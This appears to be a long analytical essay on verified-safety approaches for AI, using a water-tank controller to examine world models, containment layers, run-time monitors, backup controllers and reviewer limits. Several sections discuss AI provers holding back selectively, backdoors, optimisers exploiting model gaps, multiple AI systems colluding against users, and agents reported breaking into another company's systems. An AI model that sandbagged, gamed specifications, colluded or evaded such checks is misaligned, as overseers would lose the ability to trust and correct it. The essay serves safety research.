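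Known physics and a few simple measurements can replace decades of flow records. Suppose that all the water enters through a straight pipe 10 cm wide, from an open channel 5 m above the pipe's outlet. Energy conservation limits the speed of the water to √(2 × 9.8 × 5), or about 9.9 m a second, and friction can only slow it down. The pipe can therefore deliver at most about 4.7 m³ a minute. If the base of the tank is 20 m², the level cannot rise by more than about 0.23 m a minute, however hard it rains. The limit depends on facts about the site, such as whether the pipe is the only way in, but an inspector can check those in a day.

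The scope of this method is disputed. In the LessWrong discussion of Dickson's essay, Steve Omohundro replied that the fundamental laws behind everyday life are known. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that current theory holds at energies up to about ten billion times those of chemical bonds. Omohundro added that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and design rules, which experiments and arguments connect to those laws.

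One commenter in the same discussion doubted that the connection is so neat, because the simplifications that lead from basic physics to everyday materials differ from one application to the next, and engineers usually fill the gaps with measurements. The commenter argued that somebody who knew only quantum theory and had never seen water freeze could not predict the details of how it freezes under pressure. Another commenter replied that scientists generally know what each simplification leaves out and can do a more exact calculation if they need to.

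Even this defender of physics probably agreed with the sceptic about formal verification. Physics gives firm limits on quantities such as energy and flow, and those limits are often all a safety proof needs. Without measurements, it rarely predicts exactly how a complicated system will behave. The sceptic also said that engineers overbuild to dampen effects they cannot model well, and a verified AI programme can do the same.

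### A strong optimiser uses up the margin

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a different problem with Dalrymple's original plan. An intense search for a controller that satisfies the theorem puts adversarial pressure on the theorem, so the search may exploit any gap between the model and the world.

This can happen without bad intentions. Suppose the pump lifts water over the rim of the tank, which takes less electricity when the tank is nearly full. Training rewards a controller for saving electricity, and a verifier rejects any controller that could let the level exceed 10 m. In the model, the inflow raises the level by at most 0.3 m a minute, so a controller that starts the pump at 9.7 m passes. A level just under 9.7 m can rise to just under 10 m before the next reading, and then the pump brings it down. A good optimiser will find this controller because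 it uses the least electricity of any that the theorem allows. Both controllers have valid proofs against the same model, but the tank survived seven minutes of the storm with the pump starting at 8 m and can overflow within the first minute with the pump starting at 9.7 m.

This also weakens the statistics above, because the formula treats e as fixed, but how often the model is wrong depends on where the controller takes the system. Records collected under a cautious caretaker will underestimate e for a controller that works at the edge of what the model allows.

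In reply, Dalrymple argued that his plan would mostly consolidate science that people already understand, and that even a very capable reasoner could not settle most unknown questions in physics from existing data. On this view, an AI cannot deliberately exploit a flaw in known physics that nobody has the evidence to infer. He conceded that an AI might be able to work out a few places where the real rules differ from the model's, and that somebody would have to patch those gaps in the model.

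His reply is plausible for physics but less convincing for a power grid, because a frontier model trained on thousands of engineering reports may have learned facts about real grids that the world model omits. The reply also does not address the 9.7 m controller, which exploits a gap that no human or AI has identified.

### Pessimistic models

Dalrymple and colleagues' main answer is a pessimistic model, which allows more than can really happen. Computer scientists call this an over-approximation. In the notation above, enlarging M makes it more likely to contain all of R, but the proof of M ⊆ S then has to cover more histories, so it becomes harder or impossible.

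An engineer can make the tank model more pessimistic by raising the limit on the inflow from 0.3 to 0.5 m a minute, and the controller that starts the pump at 8 m still passes with the invariant "the level is at most 8.5 m". Below 8 m, the level rises by at most 0.5 m before the next reading, and from 8 m upwards, the pump removes at least as much as comes in. The controller that starts the pump at 9.7 m now fails, because the level could reach almost 10.2 m. If the inflow exceeds 0.5 m a minute, the pump cannot keep up, as in the earlier case of the second inlet.

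To include the storm, the model needs an assumption about how long storms last. Suppose it allows an inflow of 0.7 m a minute for at most seven minutes at a time, with at least ten minutes between storms. The controller that starts the pump at 8 m still meets the specification, since the level peaks just below 9.9 m and the pump has time to bring it down again. This theorem is much better than the original. But it needs evidence that storms never last longer than seven minutes, and an optimiser will again use up the margin the model allows, by starting the pump at 8.1 m.

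Pessimism works best where a crude limit is enough. Dalrymple has compared it to protecting hearing. A person does not have to understand music to know that sound below 80 decibels is safe. The equivalent for the tank would be a drain hole at 9.5 m, large enough to carry away any inflow the pipe can deliver.

For large systems, Dalrymple hopes to combine worst-case reasoning with ordinary probabilities. As Soares understood the idea, the model would be a large set of possible worlds, and any harmful plan would fail in at least one of them, so it could not satisfy the theorem. Probabilities would rule out absurdly unlikely cases, such as random heat motion happening to defeat the controller, since otherwise no plan could pass. Soares thought that much of the difficulty lay in this balance, and that if it could work, a very small example should show it. Dalrymple agreed that such an example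 should exist and said it was on his list.

ARIA has since invited applicants to build prototypes in simple environments such as video games. These prototypes can test the mathematics and the training, but not whether a model can be validated against the real world. A game's rules determine everything that happens in it, so a modeller who copies them correctly has an exact model, which nobody can build for a power grid.

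### Cells, chemistry and people

For some systems, the problem is the amount of computation and measurement needed. A quantum chemistry practitioner objected to Dalrymple's early plan on the grounds that simulating how atoms move in a cube 1 nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores. Dickson points out that in 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell with 2 billion atoms, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. He asked how a proof could show that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless, and thought it would require simulating whole bodies over years.

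The starting data would be just as hard to get. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes. He argues that experts have already put millions of hours into such problems, so adding many human-level AI systems would not obviously solve them soon.

A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that it attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which does not require simulating a body. Martinez Suñe objected to Dickson's claim that advocates want to guarantee failure rates of 0%. The specification can include a probability of harm, so the approach can aim for a stated level of risk.

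Both corrections are fair, but the first makes the guarantee much narrower. A machine that blocks a list of known pathogens offers no protection against a new virus, the threat that worried Dickson. His objection still stands for that threat, because a pessimistic model that treats every unfamiliar sequence as dangerous would also block most useful research.

People are harder still to model, and a list of what they might do gives a useful result only if it is short. A model of a road can limit how fast a pedestrian moves, but it is unclear what the equivalent limit would be for someone talking to a persuasive AI system. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, asked how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. If the model allows a person to do anything after reading a message, no system that sends messages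 can satisfy a demanding specification. Another comment on the post calls the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible". The reply concedes that much of the plan is in its infancy but argues that AI could help in some areas, particularly software security.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental as well as practical, and reports ongoing work showing that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. Such results concern the hardest cases, many of which designers can avoid. Omohundro makes this point about the halting problem. No program can decide whether every other program will stop, but he says engineers do not have to verify arbitrary software because they can design systems that are easy to verify. His answer works for the pump controller,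 but not for the weather or the public, which engineers do not design.

ARIA's choices suggest that it took these limits seriously. In his programme thesis, Dalrymple limits early applications to well-understood areas and says that specifications during the programme should focus on harm that comes from within the system. For a power grid, that would mean proving that the controller does not cause a blackout, without having to predict everything else that might. He also warns that even a fully transparent model of crime or other social outcomes can contain bias that is hard to notice, both in its structure and in its adjustable numbers.

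### Every method rests on assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model, arguing that every way of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. A company that tests a chatbot and then releases it assumes that users will behave roughly as the testers did. The tank's operator relied on the inflow staying below 0.3 m a minute even before anyone wrote a model, having bought a pump that removes 0.5 m.

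This is true, and it answers the objection that world models should be rejected because they can be wrong. But it does not show that writing assumptions down makes a system safer than spending the same effort on other protections. That depends on whether anyone checks the assumptions afterwards. A written limit of 0.3 m a minute helps if it prompts somebody to look up the worst storm on record, but it does harm if operators see the word "proved" and cancel the drain hole.

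They add that the AI systems people fear most are those that can carry out complicated plans reliably. If an AI system can predict the world well enough to do that, they reason, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. The argument has some force, but attack and defence need different models. A burglar needs to know about only one unlocked window, while a proof that nobody can get in has to cover the whole house. A burglar can also react to surprises, which takes less foresight than proving in advance what will happen. And the AI system's predictions might exist only inside a neural network, in a form that no auditor could read.

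The history of bridge building offers some support for using imperfect models. Dalrymple and colleagues cite figures showing that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theoretical understanding later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. The theory told engineers which forces mattered, and they added generous margins for the loads and steel flaws it did not predict. Dickson uses bridges to make the opposite point, that structural models give estimates rather than guarantees. Both are right, and a verified AI programme that made controllers as reliable as modern bridges would be valuable whether or not it called the result a guarantee.

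### Rules that hold whatever the AI does

Some useful properties can be proved with hardly any model of the outside world. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a machine that nobody can log into without the correct credentials. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) apply the idea to AI agents, which act through ordinary software that turns a model's output into steps such as reading a file or calling a tool. They leave the AI model unverified and prove that this software enforces a policy whatever the AI model outputs.

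The layer accepts only a fixed list of action types. In the proof, the AI is a procedure with no body that may return any permitted action at any step. Verifiers call this a "havoc" assumption. The theorem therefore covers every sequence of actions that any AI could choose, so it doesn't depend on the AI's training, ability or intentions. In the earlier notation, M is the most pessimistic model of the AI possible, because it contains everything the AI could do through the layer.

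Moon and Varshney tested this on PocketFlow, a small open framework for building agents. The policy has three parts:

- An agent may read files only inside its own workspace.
- It may call only tools on an approved list.
- It may take only a limited number of steps.

The Dafny proof uses an abstract description of the software and a detailed one close to the code. It shows that the abstract version obeys the policy for all possible actions, and that every step of the detailed one matches a step of the abstract one. Two Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked each part in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

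A similar layer could sit between an AI controller and the tank's pump. It would pass on the AI's commands but always switch the pump on when the sensor read 8 m or more. Like the earlier rule, this one needs no model of the rain. The layer would have enforced it throughout the storm, and the tank would still have overflowed, because the rule only restricts commands to the pump, while the operator wants to keep the water in the tank. A rule on file access is closer to the operator's aim, which is often just to keep an agent out of a folder.

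Even then, actions that are harmless one by one can have harmful effects together. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, a commenter imagined a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a remote database server and triggers an unknown bug. To rule this out, a proof would have to describe every other system the program might affect, which would again require a world model. The guarantee also depends on how narrow the list of actions is. Moon and Varshney note that if the list includes a general command line, the guarantee is only as good as the control over that command line. The method does not cover properties that concern the meaning of the AI's output, such as whether it deceives people.

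The specification can go wrong here too. The researchers' pipeline normally writes the safety property without access to the code, so that the property cannot simply describe what the code already does. For comparison, they also gave the AI access to the code. One test program had sensitive effects that matched no field in their standard template. The AI with access to the code identified the mismatch and left a field empty. The rule about that field then held trivially, just as a rule that every recorded email goes to an approved address holds if the software records no emails. The specification passed Dafny and all three of the pipeline's quality checks, including one designed to catch empty specifications.

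The proof also relies on what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, meaning that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified layer. The theorem assumes this, but it is a claim about a real computer, like the claim that the tank has only one inlet, so somebody has to establish it by inspecting and testing the system underneath. Moon and Varshney also recommend running the agent in a sandbox, because a bug in the operating system could open another route. Their example is Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that lets a program gain privileges it should not have. It had existed for almost ten years before researchers disclosed it.

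## Monitoring a deployed system for departures from its model

After deployment, engineers can keep checking whether a tank has only one inlet, or an agent only one route to the outside world. In run-time monitoring, a program compares each new measurement with what the world model allows and raises an alarm if they don't match. Dalrymple wanted to monitor the quantities that a safety certificate depends on. Ammann calls such monitoring "defense-in-depth" and describes an automated system with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, which engineers would certify as a whole.

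Mitsch and Platzer (2016) explain in *ModelPlex* why a deployed system needs monitoring even after its model has been proved safe. The proof guarantees safe behaviour only if the real system fits the verified model.

### From a world model to an alarm

Nobody measures the tank's inflow directly, but the model's equation gives it from two readings of the level and the command to the pump. The assumption that the inflow stays between 0 and 0.3 m a minute therefore becomes a condition on things the operator can measure:

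0 ≤ hₙ₊₁ − hₙ + 0.5uₙ ≤ 0.3.

In the storm described earlier, the middle term is 0.7 after the first minute, so the alarm sounds at the first reading. The tank would not overflow until the eighth minute, which leaves six full minutes to close a valve on the inlet pipe.

A monitor should react when the system departs from its model, which can happen well before the system is in danger. An alarm at 10 m would be useless because the tank would already be overflowing. An alarm at 8.3 m, the invariant from the proof, is better but can still be late. If the storm began with the level at 5 m, the level would not pass 8.3 m until the fifth minute, whereas the condition above would fail after the first minute. Mitsch and Platzer, whose main example is also a water tank, reject both alarms for this reason.

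The condition also detects faults nobody anticipated. Suppose the pump's motor floods at 7.5 m, as in the rival model that fitted all the caretaker's records. When the controller switches the failed pump on at 8 m, u is 1 but the level does not fall, so the middle term is at least 0.5 and the alarm sounds a minute later. The readings cannot distinguish a failed pump from heavy rain, but closing the valve helps in both cases.

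### Deriving the condition with a proof

For a larger system, it is easy to leave out a condition or get one slightly wrong, so ModelPlex derives the conditions from the verified model with a theorem prover. The prover starts from the claim that some run of the model leads from the previous measured state to the current one. It works through the model piece by piece, proving whatever always holds, until only a formula in ordinary arithmetic remains. A computer then evaluates the formula on the latest measurements. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to safety rules for self-driving cars, describes this last step as finishing the proof at run time.

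Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive readings passes the monitor's check, the current state satisfies the specification. The theorem covers only the run observed so far and does not guarantee future behaviour.

ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor. A model monitor, such as the tank condition above, checks whether what happened fits the model. A controller monitor checks each command before it takes effect and replaces any that the verified model does not allow. A prediction monitor checks whether the next step would still be safe if the physics differed from the model by up to a stated amount. Mitsch and Platzer need this limit because no monitor can guarantee safety if reality can differ from the model by any amount. For example, if the inflow jumped to 2.1 m a minute, the tank could overflow before the next reading.

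Measurement errors force a compromise between false alarms and missed departures. If the tank's gauge is accurate to 2 cm, the difference between two readings can be wrong by 4 cm, so a true inflow of 0.3 m can look like 0.34 m. The operator can raise the alarm limit to 0.34 m to avoid false alarms, but a true inflow of 0.38 m may then go unnoticed. Mitsch and Platzer include such errors in the model, and the prover then derives the looser condition.

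They tested the method on five existing models, including cruise control, a European train control system and a ground robot. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs to the program that runs on the machine, and tested it on ordinary commercial robots. To guarantee safety, they still had to assume that the model of the physical surroundings was faithful, and their monitors checked this as the robot ran.

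### Keeping a backup within reach

An alarm helps only if it comes while there is still time to act. With the controller that starts the pump at 9.7 m, the storm raises the level to almost 10.4 m before the first reading, so the alarm comes after the overflow.

The simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s, addresses this problem. An advanced controller that nobody has verified normally runs the system, and a decision module hands control to a simpler, verified controller before recovery becomes impossible. Dalrymple's thesis cites a later version by Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, in which even the backup controller can be unverified. Each cycle has four steps:

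1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller adds further commands that should bring the system to a state where it can stay indefinitely.
3. The decision module checks that the whole sequence is safe for every disturbance the model allows.
4. If the check succeeds, the module stores the sequence and carries out its first command. If it fails or takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the last sequence that passed.

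The proof of safety is a short induction. The system starts with a safe sequence, and the module only replaces it with another safe one, so a safe sequence is always available. A module that rejected every proposal would be just as safe, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the advanced controller keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable and the other two parts work ideally.

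Suppose the tank's inlet valve takes two minutes to close and lets water in at the full rate until then, and that the inflow never exceeds 1 m a minute, compared with 0.3 m in the model. If the controller proposes leaving the pump off at level h, the level could reach h + 1 by the next reading. With the pump on and the valve closing, it could then rise by 0.5 m a minute for two minutes, to h + 2. The module therefore accepts the proposal only if h is at most 8 m. It overrules a controller that would wait until 9.7 m, so the tank keeps its margin whatever controller training produced.

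This check covers only the tank's current level, not every level it could reach. Dalrymple thinks such checks are particularly useful where proving all cases in advance would take exponentially more computation.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 fighters flying towards one another. The neural networks meant to keep the fighters apart were built for encounters between two aircraft. With three, two of the fighters came within 175 feet of each other, when the usual minimum is 500 feet. With the decision module set to 1,500 feet, the smallest gap was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with 15.

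That last figure shows the method's weakness. The module lets the advanced controller use up nearly all the margin, and it predicts the aircraft's paths from a model that Mehmood and colleagues assume is accurate. Simplex protects against a bad controller, but it protects against a bad model only within the disturbances the modeller included. The two methods should therefore be used together, because ModelPlex's conditions show when simplex's predictions are no longer reliable.

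### How reliable the valve has to be

The tank's safety now depends on the valve closing, which is another assumption about the world. It is a better assumption to rely on than the one about rain, because the operator can test the valve every day but cannot create a storm to test the other.

As with the two pumps earlier, 300 days of evidence can then support a limit of 1 in 10,000 a day if the inflow never exceeds 0.3 m a minute in that time, the valve closes in every daily test, and the two kinds of failure are independent.

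Independence is doubtful, though, because a storm can wash branches into the valve or cut off its power, and tests in good weather would show neither problem. The motor that floods at 7.5 m is worse, because it fails whenever the tank is nearly full. In the storm, with no pump, the level would reach almost 10.1 m before the valve closed. A backup should therefore rely on as few of the main system's assumptions as possible. The drain hole at 9.5 m, for example, needs no motor, power or alarm.

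### Detection and false alarms

A single reading can break a hard limit on the inflow, but no single observation contradicts a probability. In the earlier storm model, the level rises in any given minute with probability 0.1. To test this against a suspicion that the true figure is 0.3, a monitor can start with a score of 1, multiply it by 0.3/0.1 after each rise and by 0.7/0.9 after each fall. If the model is right, the expected score stays at 1, because

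0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) = 1.

If the alarm is set at a score of 100, the chance of a false alarm is then at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. Statisticians call such a test "anytime-valid". The test is slow, however, and if the true probability is 0.3, the score takes about 30 stormy minutes on average to reach 100. Until then, the certificate gives the limit on the risk of an overflow as 1 in 59,049, when it should be 1 in 69.

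*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) tests monitors for models that allow a set of probabilities. In all 148 cases where the environment agreed with the model, false alarms stayed below the chosen limit. One design raised the alarm sooner than a simpler one in 77.2% of runs but missed more departures overall. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies the idea to the certificates themselves, and its alarm rates also stayed within the limit on two benchmark systems with valid certificates. Few false alarms are weak evidence on their own, because a monitor that never raises an alarm would also meet the limit.

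Robots controlled by large AI models often have no formal world model to compare their behaviour with, so researchers train monitors to predict failure instead. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports false alarms in 8.2% to 8.9% of successful simulated runs, close to the target rate. Under "compound drift", a test condition in which failures were frequent, the rate rose to between 19% and 37%. In one set of tasks, the monitor flagged 94.1% of failures by the end of the run. In another, it flagged only 48% of failures before the robot's fastest recorded completion time for the task, and some of those may already have been too late to prevent.

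The monitor adjusts its alarm threshold only after successful runs. When the researchers let it adjust the threshold after every run, it flagged just 29.4% of failures, presumably because the failures had come to look normal.

These rates would be hard to manage in practice. Suppose a robot does 200 tasks a day and fails at 1% of them. With false alarms in 8.2% of successful runs, staff would see about 16 false alarms a day and 2 real ones, and they might soon stop responding. The researchers had too few runs on real robots to give a false-alarm rate for those robots.

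### Where monitoring fails

A monitor can check only what somebody measures. If the tank's gauge sticks at 7.5 m with the pump off, the middle term of the condition is 0, which is consistent with the model, so the monitor raises no alarm while the tank fills. A second gauge of a different kind would expose the fault. No gauge would help with harms that are difficult to measure, such as a planning tool that is slightly unfair to one group of patients.

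Some harms are done before a monitor can raise an alarm. A company cannot recall a secret that its AI agent has emailed to a stranger, and a laboratory cannot undo the release of a pathogen. Only a check before the action, such as the simplex check, helps in these cases, and that check has to rely on the model's prediction of what the action will do.

A car can pull over and a drone can land, but other systems have no safe state to fall back on. Mehmood and colleagues' F-16s start with a backup that flies them in circles forever, but their model has no variable for fuel. A power grid is harder still, because supply and demand must be balanced from second to second even when the controller is off. Dalrymple wants a backup policy that performs the task less well but satisfies the specification in a wider range of situations. However, if engineers verify the backup against the same world model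 as the main controller, a mistake in that model can cause both controllers to fail at once.

### What monitoring asks of the model's author

Monitoring makes some mistakes in a world model much less harmful. If an AI author sets the maximum inflow at 0.3 m a minute when the true maximum is 0.4 m, the proof can't reveal the mistake, but the monitor will detect it on the first wet day, and the operator can correct the figure before anything overflows. Mitsch and Platzer treat frequent violations as a sign that the model needs revising. An author can avoid alarms by allowing a larger inflow, but that makes the proof harder or impossible.

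The author still has to get some things right the first time, including the largest possible departure from the model, how quickly the backup works, and which quantities need a sensor. These are fewer and often easier to check than a full description of the weather, but a mistake in any of them can make the alarm come too late.

Monitoring is least effective at catching problems that involve things the model leaves out. ModelPlex builds its conditions from the variables in the model and lets everything else change freely, on the assumption that it doesn't affect safety. The tank's pump could flood the garden without setting off an alarm, because the garden isn't in the model.

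## What still depends on the model's trustworthiness

If an AI model wrote the tank's world model, it also decided whether to include the garden. Neither a proof checker nor a monitor can assess that decision. A verified AI programme still has to trust the AI model on whatever its checks don't cover.

### What each check leaves open

| What the AI model produces | What a check can establish | What people still have to trust |
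|---|---|---|
| Proof of a theorem that people fixed in advance | The theorem follows from its assumptions | Almost nothing about the model |
| Program or controller with a proof | It meets the specification in the world model | Everything the specification omits |
| Specification | It is consistent and gives the right verdict on known examples | That it matches people's wishes in cases nobody tried |
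| World model | It is consistent and agrees with past records | That it holds outside those records and omits nothing important |
| Report that it found no proof | Nothing, unless it includes a counterexample | That the model really tried |

A proof of a fixed theorem requires the least trust in the model, because a dishonest model could get a false theorem accepted only by exploiting a fault in the proof checker.

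A controller needs more trust, because many designs can meet the same specification and the model chooses among them. The tank's 10 m limit allows a pump that never stops, and also one that starts and stops so often that its motor burns out. A sensible designer would avoid both without being told. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further. This reduces the incentive to exploit the specification, but the model still chooses among the designs that meet it.

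Specifications and world models need the most trust, since no checker can settle what people want or how the outside world behaves.

### Safe without being aligned

Dalrymple has argued that a system can be safe even if the AI inside it is not aligned, meaning that it does not pursue the goals people intend. In his view, the real danger is a capable AI that behaves badly in unfamiliar situations. Checking the AI against a formal model could rule out behaviour that violates the specification, whether the cause would be a misunderstood goal or deliberate deception. For example, engineers who can prove that a controller never lets a tank overflow do not need to know the controller's goals to rule out an overflow.

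He is right about the controller. But the argument covers only the system that the proof is about, so the qualification "relative to the specification" matters a great deal when an AI model helped write the specification.

When asked whether it would be better to build trust in AI without having people vet every change to its world model, Dalrymple agreed that he would prefer to trust AI systems as virtuous agents, but he feared that nobody would achieve this before AGI arrived. He described his plan as a compromise for the meantime and expected that people would eventually need something more ambitious.

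### A prover that holds back

From the outside, a prover that isn't trying as hard as it could looks the same as one working on a hard or false theorem. Training that rewards quick answers could teach a model to give up early, so it may hold back without a hidden plan.

If a prover never finds a proof, the programme wastes money but deploys nothing dangerous. Dalrymple wrote similarly of his whole plan that if one of its main assumptions were wrong, the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

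Selective failure is more worrying because it can influence which system people approve. Suppose engineers submit two tank controllers, one that starts the pump at 8 m and one that starts it at 9.7 m. If the prover finds a certificate only for the second, the engineers will probably install it, even though the first would cope better with a storm. The certificate is valid, and the checker will not flag the missing one.

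Engineers can test whether a prover is holding back by mixing in theorems they know it can prove. If it held back at random on one theorem in 20, the chance that it would prove all of 100 test theorems would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The test is much weaker against a model that holds back only on certain subjects. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system might recognise features that occur only in tests. They also cite research showing that someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger. The test theorems should therefore resemble the real work as closely as possible.

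Using a prover from a second supplier is a better safeguard. If either prover finds a proof, the checker can confirm it, and the other's failure no longer matters. If a weaker prover succeeds where a stronger one failed, the engineers also have a good reason to investigate the stronger one.

### The same mistake in every part

An honest model can do harm by repeating one mistake in several places. Suppose the tank's gauge sits 0.5 m above the floor, so it reads 0 when the water is 0.5 m deep. The site drawing shows this, but the AI model overlooks it and treats each reading as the depth. The world model, specification and proof it writes all contain this mistake, so they are consistent with each other. With the controller that starts the pump at a reading of 9.7 m, the water could rise to almost 10.5 m in a tank 10 m high. The run-time monitor would raise no alarm, because it checks the change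 between two readings, which the 0.5 m error does not affect.

A second author might have read the drawing correctly, and comparing the two versions would then have exposed the mistake. The comparison works only if the authors make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws independently, only 1% get past both, but if the second misses half of the flaws the first missed, 5% get past both.

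Studies of multiple-choice tests suggest that language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined up to 349 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of questions, random choices would have agreed a third of the time, but two Llama models, one of which probably builds on the other, agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer, the same underlying architecture or a similar size, and between more accurate models. This is a problem for a programme that plans to use two of the best models to check each other.

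*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors limit majority voting. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so on about one question in seven the vote failed even though some model had the right answer.

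A proof checker avoids this loss because it can pick out the one correct proof among 15 attempts. No comparable program can do this for world models, so adding suppliers helps much more with proofs than with the documents that the proofs depend on.

How a single model receives its tasks may also matter. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found no detectable links between one model's errors on different questions when its answers were drawn independently, but did find links when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. A programme could therefore ask for the world model and the specification in separate sessions with different prompts. This would not help if the model misread the site drawing in both sessions, because Ali's result concerns unrelated questions and the two documents describe the same tank.

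All these tests offer only a few wrong answers, so models are more likely to agree on one than to write the same wrong equation. But two authors can easily leave out the same thing, and if both forgot the garden, comparing their work would not reveal the omission.

### Reviewers who approve too much

People are supposed to catch these mistakes, but AI can produce work much faster than they can read it. If agents submit 1,000 patches a day, a reviewer who works for eight hours has about 29 seconds for each. Spending five minutes on each patch would take a team of about ten people.

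The work is also mostly good, which makes careful reading feel unnecessary. If one patch in 100 contained a serious mistake, a reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 99% of the time, so a high rate of correct verdicts is very weak evidence that anyone is reading. The people who judged rules for the capture-the-flag game leaned towards approval even though many of the rules they saw were faulty.

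A programme can estimate how many mistakes its reviewers miss by planting known mistakes among the patches. If a reviewer finds 40 of 50 planted mistakes, about a fifth of the real ones are probably getting through. If 1,000 patches a day contained 10 serious mistakes, about two a day would enter the world model. More would get through if the real mistakes were subtler than the planted ones.

Ammann wants ARIA's tools to direct reviewers' attention to where it is most needed and to record where each choice came from, so that a small team can steer and audit a much larger number of agents. This could save a great deal of time, since most patches do not deserve five minutes of review. But if an AI model decides which ones do, reviewers depend on its judgement for everything they do not see. Simple fixed rules would require less trust in the model. For example, a person could always review any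 change to a numerical limit, such as the tank's 0.3 m a minute, regardless of the AI's assessment.

### What the model did along the way

A valid proof shows that a theorem is true, but not how the model behaved while searching for the proof. The model might have copied confidential drawings or used computers without permission, and the checker would still accept the proof. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 agents it was testing broke into another company's systems.

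Dalrymple's original plan limited what the AI could do while it worked, as well as checking its output. According to one summary, the AI would run on a physically isolated computer and could only submit proposals in a formal language through a narrow channel, and every proposal would be verified before use.

Isolation does little to hinder proof search. The models on ProofBench had no internet access, and the best of them still proved all 100 theorems. Writing a world model in isolation is harder, because the author has to read papers, collect data and question experts. A closed model is also harder to isolate, because it runs on its owner's computers. The programme can restrict the tools it gives the model, but it has to rely on the owner for the rest of the isolation.

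### Whether separate AI systems would collude

A programme could divide the work among several AI systems that check one another. That would achieve little if the systems cooperated against their users, for example if a reviewing model ignored a flaw that another model had inserted on purpose.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that designers can readily avoid such collusion, even among systems that are far more intelligent than people and that nobody could trust individually. A later restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, applies the argument to AI systems that propose, criticise and carry out plans while people choose among them. Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion harder, and the gatekeeper workflow meets some of them better than others.

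| Condition that hinders collusion | In the gatekeeper workflow |
|---|---|
| There are many participants | Possible, since a programme can run many authors, critics and provers |
| Collusion fails unless everyone joins | True of proof search, and partly true of review |
| Participants differ in history and goals | Not if they are all copies of one frontier model |
| Communication is limited | Partly, because all the authors can read the shared record of changes |
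| Each decision stands alone | Possible, if each task starts a fresh session |
| Participants know little about the wider situation | True of a prover trained only on mathematics, but not of a general model |

Proof search is the safest part of the workflow because a single success is enough. If engineers run twenty provers, all twenty would have to hold back to keep a proof from them. In review, one honest critic can point out a flaw, but a person still has to recognise that the critic is right.

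Soares raised a different doubt in 2022, in a dialogue with an imaginary Drexler, whose views he warned he might be misrepresenting. He expected that if an AI system were divided into separate services, either the services would be too limited to matter or one would be so capable that it contained the whole alignment problem. Dalrymple replied that in his plan the most capable part would be the one that searches for a policy, and that formal specifications and model-checking would keep it pointed at the right objective. This is a good reply if the search is the hardest part. If modelling a power grid needs equally exceptional ability, the most capable system will be writing the documents that people find hardest to check.

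Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that if 20 systems much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, it would be hubris to think people could make them betray one another. The systems might predict each other's choices and cooperate without communicating. Another participant argued that a system caught lying would face replacement, so each of the 20 would have a reason to tell the truth before another did. Yudkowsky accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked what anyone could do with them that would matter before stronger systems arrived.

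Drexler answered that examples of collusion do not refute him. He claims only that some arrangements prevent it, so his critics would have to show that every arrangement fails, which he thought would take "something like a theorem". He is right about the logic, but a programme has to build a particular arrangement, and even if a safe one exists, the programme may not have found it. One reader noted that dictators keep their inner circles small because large ones are harder to control. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies more difficult even among people, and that designers can deliberately make AI systems more diverse than any group of conspirators.

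Dalrymple found Drexler's argument convincing for large groups of carefully arranged systems, but agreed with Yudkowsky that two unconstrained systems facing each other become almost certain to collude as they approach superintelligence. He also thought that some roles offer little opportunity for collusion. For example, a model that only suggests how to divide up a calculation has a poor channel for coordinating with other models or gaining power in the world.

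### How much the precautions help

Using different suppliers for different parts is worthwhile, mainly for proofs. For specifications and world models, the suppliers should differ in developer and design, and a programme should measure whether they also fail differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes one way to measure this. Each model answers the same question five times, the answers of two models are paired, and the measure is how often both are wrong in the same way among the pairs in which at least one is wrong. A programme could run such a test on modelling problems with known solutions before choosing which models write its specifications and world models.

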